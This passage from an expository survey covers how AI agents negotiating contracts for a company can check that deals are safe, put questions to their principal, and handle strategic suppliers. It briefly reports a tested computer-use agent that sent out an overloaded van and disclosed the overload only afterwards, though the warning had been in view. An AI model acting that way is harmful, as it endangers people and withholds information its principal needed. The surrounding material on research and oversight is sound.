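*u*\*(*r*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>b</sub>) − *u*\*(*r*<sub>b</sub>, *h*<sub>b</sub>).

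Only the recorded attributes differ between the two terms, so the test works again, however much the company cares about *h*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the corresponding result for their robot. If the robot can't alter the omitted attributes, and its proxy is the human's utility with those attributes held at their starting values, then every gain in the proxy is a gain in the human's utility.

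The proxy has to reflect the company's preferences under current conditions, including those the contract does not affect. A delay may cost the company $10 to $60 a day while its warehouse holds spare parts, and far more once the parts run out. If the agent still uses the $10 to $60 range after that, a harmful contract can pass the test, even though the contract does not affect the stock.

The rule is useful because the agent only has to know whether something changes, not what the company thinks of the change. But this requires a list of the changes and a way to observe them, and both are hard to get.

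Almost every contract changes something nobody mentions. Switching suppliers, for example, brings a different lorry into the yard, gives another firm the company's address, and loses the old supplier a customer. Taken literally, the rule forbids all such contracts. Making an exception requires judging which changes matter, and the agent doesn't know that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about telling a robot to minimise its impact. Nobody cares if the robot breaks a vase while carrying boxes of medical equipment to trauma patients.

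The other difficulty is that the company can't observe everything a supplier does. It can see whether its parts have arrived, but it can't tell whether the supplier has sold a copy of the order data. The agent could ask the supplier to replace the clause with a promise not to resell the data. The model would then correctly describe what the contract permits, but the guarantee would hold only if the supplier kept its promise, which the company can't check.

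### Asking about side effects

An agent that can list the changes can ask about them instead of refusing them all. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a method for choosing the questions. The agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It treats the unsure ones as forbidden until the user gives permission. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving boxes or opening doors.

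The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. A feature is worth asking about only if the best plan would change it under some possible set of answers. The robot may then ask the user one query about at most *k* features. It chooses the query by minimax regret, measured against the best alternative query.

The same method works for contracts. Suppose the new supplier can now match the current supplier's 2-day delivery, so the cost of delay no longer matters, and it offers three versions of the contract.

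| Version | Price | Gain over $540 | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $530 | $10 | None |
| Publicity | $500 | $40 | The supplier names the company in its advertising |
| Data | $470 | $70 | The supplier resells the order data and stores it abroad |

The supplier would also like to print its logo on the crates but offers no discount for this, so the agent can sign a version that leaves the logo out, without asking anything.

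If it may ask about one change, it should ask about publicity. Permission to resell the data would be useless without permission to store it abroad. If it may ask about two, the best query is different:

| Changes in the query | Worst case for this query | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Resale and storage abroad | The company would accept only publicity | 40 − 10 = $30 |
| Publicity and either of the others | The company would accept everything except publicity | 70 − 10 = $60 |

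The agent should now leave publicity out and ask about resale and storage. Whatever the company replies, the agent signs only a version whose side effects it knows are acceptable, so a badly chosen query can lose the company a discount but can't make the contract unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials, in which a robot crossed a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The method found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was largest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. In the basic method a feature is either free to change or not, so the company can't reply that it would accept resale for a discount of at least $250. To use such an answer, an agent has to add resale to the utility function, with a price.

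The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the agent already has. A company whose present supplier is about to close may have no safe plan, because going without parts would stop its factory. For this case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, have the agent ask one question at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose two suppliers remain. Both insist on reselling data, one also wants publicity, and the other also wants to store the data abroad. The company has a 50% chance of accepting resale and a 60% chance of accepting each of the other terms. Starting with resale, the term both suppliers share, takes 1.7 questions on average. Starting with one of the terms the company is more likely to accept takes 2.24. These figures come from an example in the paper with the same structure.

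Both methods assume that the agent has a complete list of features and knows which ones each plan would change. They work when the agent doesn't know the value of a change, but not when it has never represented the change. An agent with no concept of data resale can't ask about it and still can't tell companies A and B apart.

Later work tries to reduce this gap. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that are unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. It proposes that the agent learn from the user's feedback, or that someone change the agent's surroundings so that it does less damage. The company could change the surroundings by ordering under part numbers that reveal nothing about its products. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets the agent choose what kind of feedback to request, and reports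 fewer harmful side effects in four simulated settings. Feedback would come too late for the company if it arrived only after the company's launch plans were on sale.

A more practical step before signing is to describe the whole contract to the principal, including the parts that don't seem to matter. According to *Beyond expert users* (2026), AI shopping assistants tend to repeat features that the user already knows about instead of raising new ones. With gpt-4.1-mini, replacing the assistants' product descriptions with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue raised the share of relevant preferences that emerged from 44% to 61%, and the accuracy of the final choices from 36% to 46%. Even with the full list, well over a third of the relevant preferences stayed hidden. A contract's effects may also be harder to list in full, since they aren't a fixed set like the features in a catalogue.

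The agent must also wait for its principal's answer before signing. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks with a harm that the instructions didn't mention. In one run, the agent sent out a van carrying 1,150 kg, over its 800 kg limit, and mentioned the overload only afterwards, even though the email with the warning had been open since the first step. In another task, an agent stopped before booking a spa treatment that was unsafe for the customer and asked what to do instead. A company that relies on its agent to ask questions should therefore have the signing system block the contract until a reply arrives, rather than trust the agent to hold back when it notices a problem.

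## What can the agent do when the check gives no clear answer?

The contract at $500 with delivery in 3 days fails the strict test because a day's delay might cost the company up to $60, yet the contract would benefit the company if each day's delay costs it less than $40. The agent can find out more about the company's preferences or try to change the terms so that the missing information matters less, rather than sign on a hunch or turn the contract down. Questions take up the principal's time, though, and suppliers usually want something in return for better terms.

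### What an answer is worth

The value of a question is the difference between the agent's expected gain if it decides after hearing the answer and its expected gain if it decides now. Suppose the agent treats every cost from $10 to $60 as equally likely and wants the highest average gain. If it signs now, it gains $5 on average. If it first asks whether a day costs more than $40, there is a 60% chance that the company says no, in which case the agent signs and gains $15 on average. If the company says yes, the agent declines and gains nothing. Asking first therefore yields an average of 0.6 × $15 = $9, which is $4 more than signing now, so the question is worth up to $4. If answering would take more than $4 of the production manager's time, the agent does better to sign without asking.

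Asking for the exact cost is worth no more than this, because the exact figure would lead to the same decision. Asking about a different threshold is worth less. For a threshold of *x* dollars, with *x* between 20 and 60, the average gain is (*x* − 10)(70 − *x*)/100, which peaks at $9 when *x* is 40. Asking about a threshold below $20 is worthless. For example, if the agent asks whether a day costs more than $15, it will sign whatever the company replies, since even a "yes" leaves an average cost of $37.50.

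*Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) proves more general versions of both results. The agent in the paper negotiates over many possible agreements and can ask whether any one of them is worth more than a chosen threshold. If neither answer would change that agreement's place in the agent's plan of offers, the question's value is zero. If the agent considers all values of the agreement within a range equally likely, the question's value is a quadratic function of the threshold in each case the agent has to consider, so the agent can calculate the best threshold directly.

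The next table repeats the calculation for other prices. In each row, the agent asks whether a day costs more than the contract would save on the price.

| Price | Best average without asking | Average after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| $520 | $0 (decline) | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $505 | $0 (sign or decline) | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| $500 | $5 (sign) | $9.00 | $4.00 |
| $490 | $15 (sign) | $16.00 | $1.00 |
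| $481 | $24 (sign) | $24.01 | $0.01 |

The question is worth most at $505, where the agent has no reason to lean either way. At $481 it is worth a cent.

An agent that signs only with a guarantee declines every contract in the table unless it gets an answer, so at $481 the same question is worth $24.01 to it. It also has to choose its threshold more carefully. At a price of $500, if it asks whether a day costs more than $41, a "no" still leaves a possible loss of $1, so it has to decline whatever the answer. If it asks about $39 instead, it gives up only a cent of the average gain. If it is unsure where to set the threshold, it should therefore err on the low side.

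### Choosing among many questions

With several unknowns, the agent also has to decide what to ask about first. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choose questions by how far the answers would reduce the minimax regret, the smallest limit the agent can put on its shortfall from the best option. They use a standard form of question, in which the user chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability *l* and the worst otherwise. If the user prefers the guaranteed outcome, its utility is above *l*, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

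Three ways of scoring a question can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose three new suppliers make offers, and the company can accept only one. Each offer depends on a different unknown and could leave the company anywhere from $20 worse off to $30 better off. If the agent declines them all, it may miss a gain of $30, and if it accepts one at random, it may end up $50 below the best choice. Its minimax regret before asking any question is therefore $30.

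- **Worst-case improvement** scores a question by its less helpful answer. Here every question scores zero. If the first offer turns out to be poor, either of the others might still be worth $30, so the regret stays where it was, and the agent gives up before asking anything.
- **Average improvement** gives both answers equal weight. The highest score goes to the question of whether the first offer gains more than $30, because a "yes" would remove all regret. But a "yes" is impossible, so the agent learns nothing and then picks the same question again.
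- **Expected improvement** weights each answer by its probability. The best question is whether an offer gains more than $15. There is a 30% chance of a "yes", which would cut the regret to $15, so the expected reduction is $4.50.

Expected improvement was the most effective of the three in Wang and Boutilier's experiments, but it requires probabilities for the answers, which minimax regret on its own does not. All three evaluate one question at a time, so they can miss questions that are useful only together, such as whether the supplier may resell the company's data and whether it may store the data abroad. Looking several questions ahead would find these combinations but would require far more computation.

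*Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) applies the idea to a data centre, where a program divides computing power among several workload managers. Valuing a share for one manager takes computationally demanding simulation, so the program requests values for only a few shares. It assumes that a larger share is never worth less than a smaller one, so the values of any two shares set limits on the values of all shares between them. The program then finds the alternative that could outperform its current choice of division by the most, and requests values for shares near those in either division.

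In sample runs with three and four managers, the minimax regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions, much faster than with random or evenly spaced questions. It fell more slowly with four managers because there was more to learn. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* takes a similar approach to products that a buyer can configure in many ways, asking questions until an approximately optimal choice is possible.

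However, asking more questions doesn't always settle the check. Boutilier and colleagues prove that for some utility functions, no finite number of questions brings the regret below half of the largest gap between a manager's best and worst values. This happens when the value jumps at an unknown point. A factory with a stock of spare parts may have preferences like this, because a delay does almost no harm until the last part is gone and a great deal after that. An agent checking one fixed contract can avoid the problem by asking about that contract's delivery date, but an agent that could still agree to any date may never find exactly when the harm jumps.

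### Asking while the negotiation is under way

During a negotiation, the agent doesn't need to know the value of offers that nobody will make or accept. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, let it put off each question until the answer might affect its next move. They show that the agent's problem has the same form as a known puzzle about closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown prize, opening one costs money, and the player can keep only one prize. The best strategy gives each box an index *z*, which is the number that solves

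expected value of max(prize − *z*, 0) = cost of opening the box.

The player opens boxes from the highest index down and stops once a prize already found is worth more than every remaining index.

Suppose each question costs the company $1. The contract at $500 could change the company's position by anything from −$20 to +$30, and a second offer by anything from $0 to $10. Both gain $5 on average. The index is $20 for the contract at $500 and about $5.50 for the second offer, so the agent asks about the contract at $500 first. If that contract turns out to gain the company more than $5.50, the agent signs it without asking about the second offer. A wider range makes an offer more worth asking about because the agent can still turn it down if the answer is bad.

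The index also allows for the chance that the other side will refuse. In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for Alice, for whom having no software is worth 0.2. Each question lowers her utility by 0.2.

| Offer | Value to Alice | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | Certain | 0.37 |
| Middling | 0.4 to 0.6 | Certain | 0.30 |
| Best | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

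The agent starts with the risky offer, the only one that might be worse for Alice than no deal. It turns to the best offer only if the risky one is worth less than 0.325.

Baarslag and Gerding tested the strategy in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible agreements each. It did better than four simpler strategies, most clearly when the penalty for each question was between 0.1 and 0.7. When the penalty was above about 0.65, the best choice was to ask nothing and walk away. The simulation drew the user's true values from the same probabilities the agent assumed, so the results don't show how well the strategy performs when the agent's beliefs are wrong.

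Their agent may propose or accept only offers whose value it has learned, because otherwise it could not guarantee the user at least the value of no deal. This rule is stricter than necessary for an agent that can test a contract over every compatible utility function. Such an agent could sign the second offer above without asking anything, because that offer can't make the company worse off. The method also treats the value of each offer as a separate unknown, whereas in the supplier example one answer about the cost of delay determines the value of every combination of price and delivery time. Baarslag and Gerding mention asking about such underlying weights as a possible extension.

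Mohammad and Nakadai's questions are easier to answer, since the user only has to say whether an agreement is worth more than a given amount. In ten scenarios from a negotiation competition, with between 11 and 1,001 possible agreements, their agent did better on average than Baarslag and Gerding's strategy, and slightly better than an earlier method that chose from a fixed list of questions. But their method took more than a thousand times as long to choose questions as Baarslag and Gerding's index did, and it assumes that the other side will not walk away in the meantime.

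In some markets, the agent has no time to ask its principal questions. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* gives the example of households that trade electricity with each other too quickly for people to take part. In such a market, the agent has to ask its questions beforehand.

### Learning from a ranking

A principal may find it easiest to rank a few example outcomes. Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, use a linear program to turn such a ranking into utilities. In each pair of outcomes, the preferred one should get at least as high a utility as the other, and the program looks for the utility function with the smallest total shortfall from this goal. The principal also has to name the best possible outcome, which gets a utility of 1. Otherwise, the program could satisfy any ranking by giving every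 outcome a utility of zero.

Suppose the company would rather pay $530 for delivery in 2 days than $520 for delivery in 3, and would rather pay $500 for 3 days than $560 for 2. A day's delay therefore costs it between $10 and $60. The program may return any cost in this range, since they all fit both preferences. If it returns $20, the contract at $500 appears to gain the company $20, although the company could lose that much. The agent can use a single estimate to decide what to offer next, but it needs the whole range to guarantee that the company is no worse off.

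Tsimpoukis and colleagues tried the method on simulated members of an energy cooperative, who negotiated over how much electricity to trade in each period and whether it should be green. They report that the estimates quickly became accurate with very little information and that the agent negotiated well. But its opponent in the negotiation test never accepted an offer, so the test could show how well the agent chose its offers but not what deals it would have reached. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes a 2020 competition in which each agent started with a partial ranking of the outcomes and could ask for more information at a penalty.

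All these methods assume the agent already has a list of the features that matter. A language model can ask more open questions, but it may miss some that matter, as the AI shopping assistants in *Beyond expert users* did.

### When an answer is wrong

Suppose a day's delay costs the company $55. The production manager counts idle staff but forgets the penalties the company owes its own customers, and says a day's delay costs less than $40. Nothing else the agent knows contradicts this, so the contract at $500 passes as guaranteed safe, and the company loses $15. The proof behind the guarantee requires the company's true utility function to be among the compatible ones, and a single wrong answer can rule that function out.

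The agent can detect some mistakes because they contradict the company's other statements. If the company has said that a day costs at most $60 and later says that it would pay $70 to save one, no cost fits both statements, and Tsimpoukis and colleagues' program reports a shortfall. They write that the method can pinpoint errors in this way, but with only two conflicting statements it can't identify the wrong one, because every cost from $60 to $70 gives the same total shortfall of $10. The agent should ask the company again instead of using whichever cost the solver returns.

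If the agent cares about averages, it can include the risk of error in the value of the question. Suppose the company gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever its true cost. Asking whether a day costs more than $40 then leads to an average gain of 9 − 13*e* dollars. At an error rate of 10%, that is still $2.70 more than the gain from signing without asking. At about 31%, asking has no advantage. But even at 10%, a contract signed after a "no" has a 7% chance of losing money, so the answer no longer guarantees that the company will be no worse off.

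The agent can add a safety margin. If the manager's estimate could be up to $5 too low, the agent can ask whether a day costs more than $35 and sign only if the manager says no. When the manager's answers are accurate, a margin of *m* dollars lowers the average gain by *m*²/100 dollars.

| Margin | Threshold in the question | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $9.00 |
| $5 | $35 | $8.75 |
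| $10 | $30 | $8.00 |
| $20 | $20 | $5.00 |

Small margins do little harm because they affect only contracts that would bring little gain anyway. They don't help if the manager has misunderstood the question and gives, say, the cost of a week.

To protect against a misunderstanding, the agent can require that the contract still pass when any one answer is left out. If at most one answer is wrong, one of these checks uses only true answers, so its result holds. In the example, the agent would need two separate answers that each put the cost at $40 or less. At $2 each, they would cost $4, which is all the question is worth to an agent that cares only about the average. A cautious agent, for which the question is worth $9, would still gain from asking.

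The two answers should come from different people or take different forms, because someone who has forgotten the penalties once will probably forget them again. The form of a question can change the answer, as in the experiment with the polluted beach, so it seems sensible for at least one question to present the choice itself, by asking whether the company would rather pay $500 for 3 days or $540 for 2.

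### A right to withdraw

Sometimes the answer won't arrive before the offer expires. The production manager may be away, or the company may not learn what a delay costs until it sees next month's orders. The parties could agree that the company has to buy only if a day's delay costs it less than $40, but the supplier can't verify that cost, and the company could lie about it if it changed its mind.

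*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) counts this among three problems with contracts that depend on future events. The other two are that people can't foresee every relevant event and that the number of combinations of events soon becomes unmanageable. Sandholm and Lesser propose letting either party withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by paying a penalty set in the contract. They call this a leveled commitment contract because the size of the penalties determines how committed the parties are, from free to leave when there are no penalties to practically bound when the penalties are very high.

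Suppose the company can cancel for $5 once it knows what a delay costs, and then return to its old supplier at $540. It will cancel if a day of delay costs more than $45, because keeping the contract would then lose it more than $5. It has a 70% chance of keeping the contract, with an average gain of $12.50, and a 30% chance of cancelling and paying the $5. The average gain is 0.7 × 12.50 − 0.3 × 5 = $7.25, compared with $5 for a binding contract. The company can also lose at most $5 instead of $20. If it had to pay the $5 whether or not it cancelled, the average gain would be only $4.

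The right to cancel also helps when goods are worth little without each other. If a traveller buys flights for $300 and then finds the hotel full, she loses $300, but if she can cancel the flights for $50, she loses only $50. Sandholm and Lesser also suggest that an agent could bid on the basis of a rough calculation and do a careful one only if it wins. This saves a lot of work, as long as the agent finishes the careful calculation before its right to cancel expires.

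Both parties can gain when both may withdraw. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, a buyer who needs a task done and a seller who can do it consider a contract before either knows what other offers it will get. The buyer's best outside offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the seller's any price from 0 to 110. The buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the seller expects to earn 55 elsewhere, so no binding price suits both. They can still agree on a price of 52.5 if the buyer may leave by paying the seller 30 and the seller may leave by paying the buyer 20. The buyer's average cost falls to about 45.8, and the seller's average income rises to about 61.7. Both gain because each can still take an unusually good outside offer and is compensated if the other leaves.

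Sandholm and Lesser prove that this holds more generally. Under fairly mild conditions on the outside offers, for any binding contract there is a leveled one that gives both parties a higher expected payoff. However, the result only concerns average payoffs, and it assumes that both parties are risk-neutral and know how likely the various outside offers are.

### What the supplier wants in return

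A right to cancel hurts the supplier, which can no longer count on the sale. Suppose filling the order costs the supplier $460, and it spends nothing until the cancellation period ends. The next table compares the contract at $500 with three changes that would limit the company's loss.

| Terms | Company's worst result | Company's average | Supplier's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500, binding | −$20 | +$5.00 | $40.00 |
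| $500, cancel for $5 | −$5 | +$7.25 | $29.50 |
| $500, cancel free | $0 | +$9.00 | $24.00 |
| $480, binding | $0 | +$25.00 | $20.00 |

If the company would sign the binding contract anyway, the right to cancel for $5 is a poor bargain, because it gives the company another $2.25 on average and costs the supplier $10.50. Cancelling leaves the two worse off in total because the sale always gains one of them more than it loses the other. Even if a day costs the company $60, it loses only $20 from a sale that earns the supplier $40. If the supplier raised the price by more than about $3.40 in exchange for the right, the company would do better on average with the binding contract at $500.

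But if the company insists on a guarantee, the binding contract at $500 would lead to no sale and no profit. The supplier would then do better with any of the three changes than by holding out, although the company would have to tolerate a loss of $5 to accept the change in the second row. The supplier would rather let the company cancel free of charge than lower the price to $480. But if the supplier has to buy $20 of materials before the company decides, its average profit with free cancellation falls to $16, and it would do better to cut the price. An agent that asks only for the right to cancel may therefore miss an offer that would suit both sides better.

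### When the supplier can leave too

The $5 limit on the company's loss depends on who may leave and on what the company can go back to. Suppose the supplier can also leave by paying $5, and it finds another buyer at $530. It leaves and is still $25 better off after paying the company. If the old supplier has meanwhile raised its price to $570, the company now pays $30 more than it did at the start. Even with the $5 compensation, it is $25 worse off than if it had never signed, a larger loss than the binding contract could have caused.

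Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that the party left behind can lose more than the other gains, even after the penalty. They also assume that the two parties' outside offers are independent, which is unlikely in a shortage. When parts are scarce, the supplier gets its best offers and the company would find the parts hardest to replace.

The penalties can differ. If the new supplier has to pay $30 to leave, it will do so only for an offer above $530, and the company can then afford the old supplier's higher price. Or the company can keep the old supplier's offer open until the new supplier can no longer withdraw. If it can't do either, it should check the new supplier's departure as a separate way the contract could end, as it would check a late delivery.

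Giving both parties the right to leave can also tempt one of them to stay too long. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, a seller who considered only its own offers would leave for any price above 72.5, the contract price plus the penalty. If the seller has to decide first, it does better to leave only for an offer above 87, because if it stays, the buyer may leave and pay it 30, whereas leaving means paying 20 itself.

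The company also has a reason to wait for the supplier to leave first. If a day costs the company $50, it loses $5 by cancelling and $10 by keeping the contract. But if the supplier leaves first, and the old supplier still charges $540, the company gains $5. Waiting is better on average if the chance that the supplier will leave is above one third. If the company waits and the supplier stays, the company loses $10, twice the $5 limit that the right to cancel was supposed to provide. To keep that limit, the agent has to cancel as soon as it learns that staying would cost more than $5, whatever it expects the supplier to do.

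### Approval and trial periods

A term that makes the contract subject to the principal's approval works like a short-term right to cancel free of charge. In the notation for commitments, the company promises to pay only if the principal approves and the parts arrive. The supplier will presumably not start work before it hears back, so the main drawbacks are that the work is delayed, the supplier has to hold its price, and the decision takes up the principal's attention.

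The agent can save most of that attention by asking for approval only when the check is undecided. With delivery in 3 days, it can sign at $475 and decline at $535 on its own, but it should send the $500 contract to the company. The agent can also use the check to write the request. If it writes that the contract loses money when a day's delay costs more than $40, the manager has a specific claim to judge. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) considers users' lack of trust one of the main obstacles to automated negotiation, and suggests that agents explain their actions and state how likely bad outcomes are, both of which such a request would partly do.

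Approval protects the company only if the person who gives it thinks about the question. A manager who approves everything gives the same protection as one who always answers that a day costs less than $40. The contract should specify that silence means refusal, since otherwise a contract that nobody has read could take effect when the time runs out. Seeking approval may not be worth the effort for small deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* relied on interviews before trading began instead of approval for each sale.

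If the company itself doesn't know what a delay costs, asking it a question or requesting its approval won't help, and a trial period may be the only way to find out. Suppose the company needs ten shipments, and each would change its position by 40 − *d* dollars, where *d* is the cost of a day's delay.

| Plan | Worst result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign for all ten | −$200 | +$50 |
| Try one, then decide on the other nine | −$20 | +$86 |
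| Learn the cost first, then decide | $0 | +$90 |

The trial is almost as good as knowing the cost in advance, because the company risks a loss on only one shipment and uses what it learns for the other nine. Even if the supplier raised the price of the trial shipment, the trial would still be better on average than signing for all ten, as long as the increase was less than $36. With $36 added, though, the company could lose $56 on the trial.

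These figures assume that one shipment reveals everything the company needs to know, that the old supplier will take the company back, and that the new supplier will keep its price for the remaining shipments. One shipment may well show what an ordinary delay costs, but it provides much less information about rare failures. If the supplier delivers late one time in ten, a single trial shipment has a 90% chance of arriving on time, and the company would need 29 shipments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one late delivery. Even a long trial can mislead the company if the supplier knows which shipments are part of the trial and takes extra care with them.

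## Does the guarantee hold against a counterparty that acts strategically?

The check by Desai and colleagues assumes that every party is rational and that everyone knows this. The program can then ignore any ending that a party could reach only by acting against its own interests. In the earlier purchase, when only the seller has made a commitment and the buyer pays first, the program assumes that the seller will deliver, which gains the buyer 1.

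If the seller keeps the goods after the buyer has paid, the buyer loses 5. Suppose the seller's cost of supplying the goods rises from 4 to 6 after payment. Delivering then leaves it with 1 and keeping the goods leaves it with 2, so a rational seller will break its promise. A buyer who is unsure whether the seller will deliver should pay only if the chance of delivery is above five sixths.

Rational parties can also fail to coordinate when a situation has several equilibria. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

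| Choices | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant may expect the other to give way and so insist on its own principal's favourite slot. Nobody then meets, although both assistants acted rationally given their beliefs. Suppose that taking part lowers each principal's payoff by 0.5. Every agreement on a slot still leaves both principals better off, so a program that checks only those equilibria will pass the arrangement. But if the assistants choose different slots, each principal loses 0.5.

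### Predicted outcomes and permitted outcomes

An agent can check either only the outcomes it predicts or every outcome the contract permits. Suppose the new supplier offers the parts for $475 and promises delivery within 5 days. It normally delivers on day 3, because storing the parts longer costs it $15 a day. As before, *d* is the cost of a day's delay.

| Delivery | Change from signing | Range |
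|---|---|---|
| Day 3, as predicted | 65 − *d* | +$5 to +$55 |
| Day 5, as permitted | 65 − 3*d* | −$115 to +$35 |

The contract passes a check of predicted outcomes. But if another customer pays the supplier $50 to go first, the supplier can make the company wait until day 5 and gain $20 without breaking any promise.

The contract fails the stricter check of the outcomes it permits. A contract that passes is safe against any counterparty that keeps its commitments, however clever or hostile, even if the agent knows nothing about the counterparty's preferences. The check can be less strict about the company's own choices, since the company needs only one plan that is safe whatever the supplier does.

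The stricter check also rejects contracts because of outcomes that will probably never happen. A contract that allows delivery on day 5 would pass only if the price fell to $360. A better remedy is a discount of $60 for each day after the third. The company then gains at least $5 whichever permitted day the supplier delivers, and the supplier can still deliver late if another customer pays enough.

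As a compromise, the agent could ignore only the counterparty's strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if the counterparty has another action that serves it better whatever anyone else does. This assumes less than equilibrium play, but the agent still needs to know something about the counterparty. For example, an agent that doesn't know about the other customer would wrongly treat late delivery as dominated.

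### Offers designed to pass

A counterparty that knows the check can work out the worst terms the agent will accept. With delivery fixed at 3 days, the company's agent accepts any price up to $480. A supplier that knows this will ask for $480, even if it would have sold for $465. Suppliers can also find the limit without knowing the check, by starting high and lowering the price a dollar at a time until the agent signs.

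The guarantee still holds at $480, but the company's gain depends on how much its agent knows. Suppose a day's delay actually costs the company $20.

| What the agent knows about the cost of a day | Highest price it accepts | Company's gain at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Between $10 and $60 | $480 | $40 |
| At most $40 | $500 | $20 |
| Exactly $20 | $520 | $0 |

If a supplier always asks for the highest acceptable price, an agent that learns more about its principal gets worse deals. The opposite is true if filling the order costs the supplier $490, because the agent in the first row then gets no deal and the agent in the second gains $20. An agent should therefore use the check as a limit and bargain for better terms, instead of signing the first offer that passes.

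The supplier can also shift a loss onto an attribute that the agent's model omits, as with the resale of order data. Harder bargaining doesn't prevent this, so the agent has to refuse any terms its model doesn't cover until the company approves them.

### Threats that worsen the baseline

A threat can make a bad contract pass the check if the agent compares the contract with what would happen after a refusal. In the earlier example, the new supplier can threaten to raise the price of a component that the present supplier needs. The next table shows how bad a contract can pass because of this threat.

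| Present supplier's price after a refusal | Highest price that passes for 3 days | Change from the company's position today |
|---|---|---|
| $540 (no threat) | $480 | $0 to +$50 |
| $570 | $510 | −$30 to +$20 |
| $640 | $580 | −$100 to −$50 |

Each dollar of threatened harm raises the acceptable price by a dollar. The contract in the last row counts as safe even though it leaves the company worse off than it is today at every possible delay cost.

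The agent could compare offers with $540 whatever the supplier threatens. A supplier that knows this gains nothing by making a threat, and carrying it out may cost it sales of the component. Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) that players may want a reputation for resisting coercion for this reason. But if the supplier has already bound itself to raise the component's price, a company that ignores the threat and turns down the $510 offer will pay $570. It would have done better to sign unless a day's delay costs it $60 or more.

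A price rise isn't a threat if it only reflects more expensive materials. In that case the price will rise to $570 whatever the company decides, so $570 is the right baseline. To tell the difference, the agent can ask whether the supplier would still raise the price if it had no contract to offer the company. When the answer is unclear, a sensible rule is to sign automatically only if the contract passes against both baselines, and to send it to the principal if it passes only against the worse one.

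### When should an agent reveal preferences?

Keeping preferences secret protects a principal from offers that take the whole gain, but it can also prevent a deal. Suppose filling the order costs the supplier $460, and the supplier makes a single offer. It believes a day's delay costs the company either $20 or $60, with equal probability. If it asks for $480, the company will accept in either case, and the supplier makes $20. If it asks for $520, only a company with the lower delay cost will accept, so the supplier has a 50% chance of making $60, or $30 on average. It therefore asks for $520, and if the company has the higher delay cost, there is no deal, although both sides would have gained at $470.

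A company that could prove its delay cost was $60 would get an offer at $480, but would gain nothing from it. A company with the lower delay cost can be worse off if it reveals that cost. If the supplier thought $60 much more likely, it would ask for $480, and the company with the lower cost would gain $40 by staying silent but nothing by revealing its cost.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to. In its example, one country offers to divide a disputed territory with another, whose army may be weak or strong. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, a strong second country goes to war. Inspectors could prevent the war by confirming the army's strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack, so the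 second country refuses the inspection. A company could face the same problem if it had to prove its delay cost with an order book that also showed its launch dates.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals the information only if the other party's device is committed to revealing its own and carrying out an agreed plan. If one party submits a different device, the others withhold their information and punish that party. For example, the company could reveal its delay cost only to an agent bound to split the gain equally. The price would be $490 if a day of delay costs $20 and $470 if it costs $60, and the company would gain in both cases.

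Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible result, including every efficient one, in which each party expects at least what it could secure if the others punished it. This minimum can be below the baseline, so an equilibrium may still leave a principal worse off than if it had not taken part. The theorem also requires that nobody can disclose false information. If the supplier had to take the company's word, a company with a delay cost of $20 would claim a cost of $60 and save another $20. Di Giovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation, since current systems lack these abilities.

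### Improving a game without predicting it

A safe Pareto improvement changes how the agents interact so that every party does at least as well as it would have otherwise, however the original interaction would have gone. This means nobody has to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach.

Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so raising an army is better whatever the other country does, and both representatives will do it. Their only remaining choice is whether to demand the desert, and if both do, the countries go to war.

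The parliaments don't know how their representatives will choose, but they can agree to change their instructions. Each tells its representative not to raise an army, and to treat two competing demands as if they were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise one country could arm and invade. The numbers in the next table are illustrative, with Aliceland's listed first.

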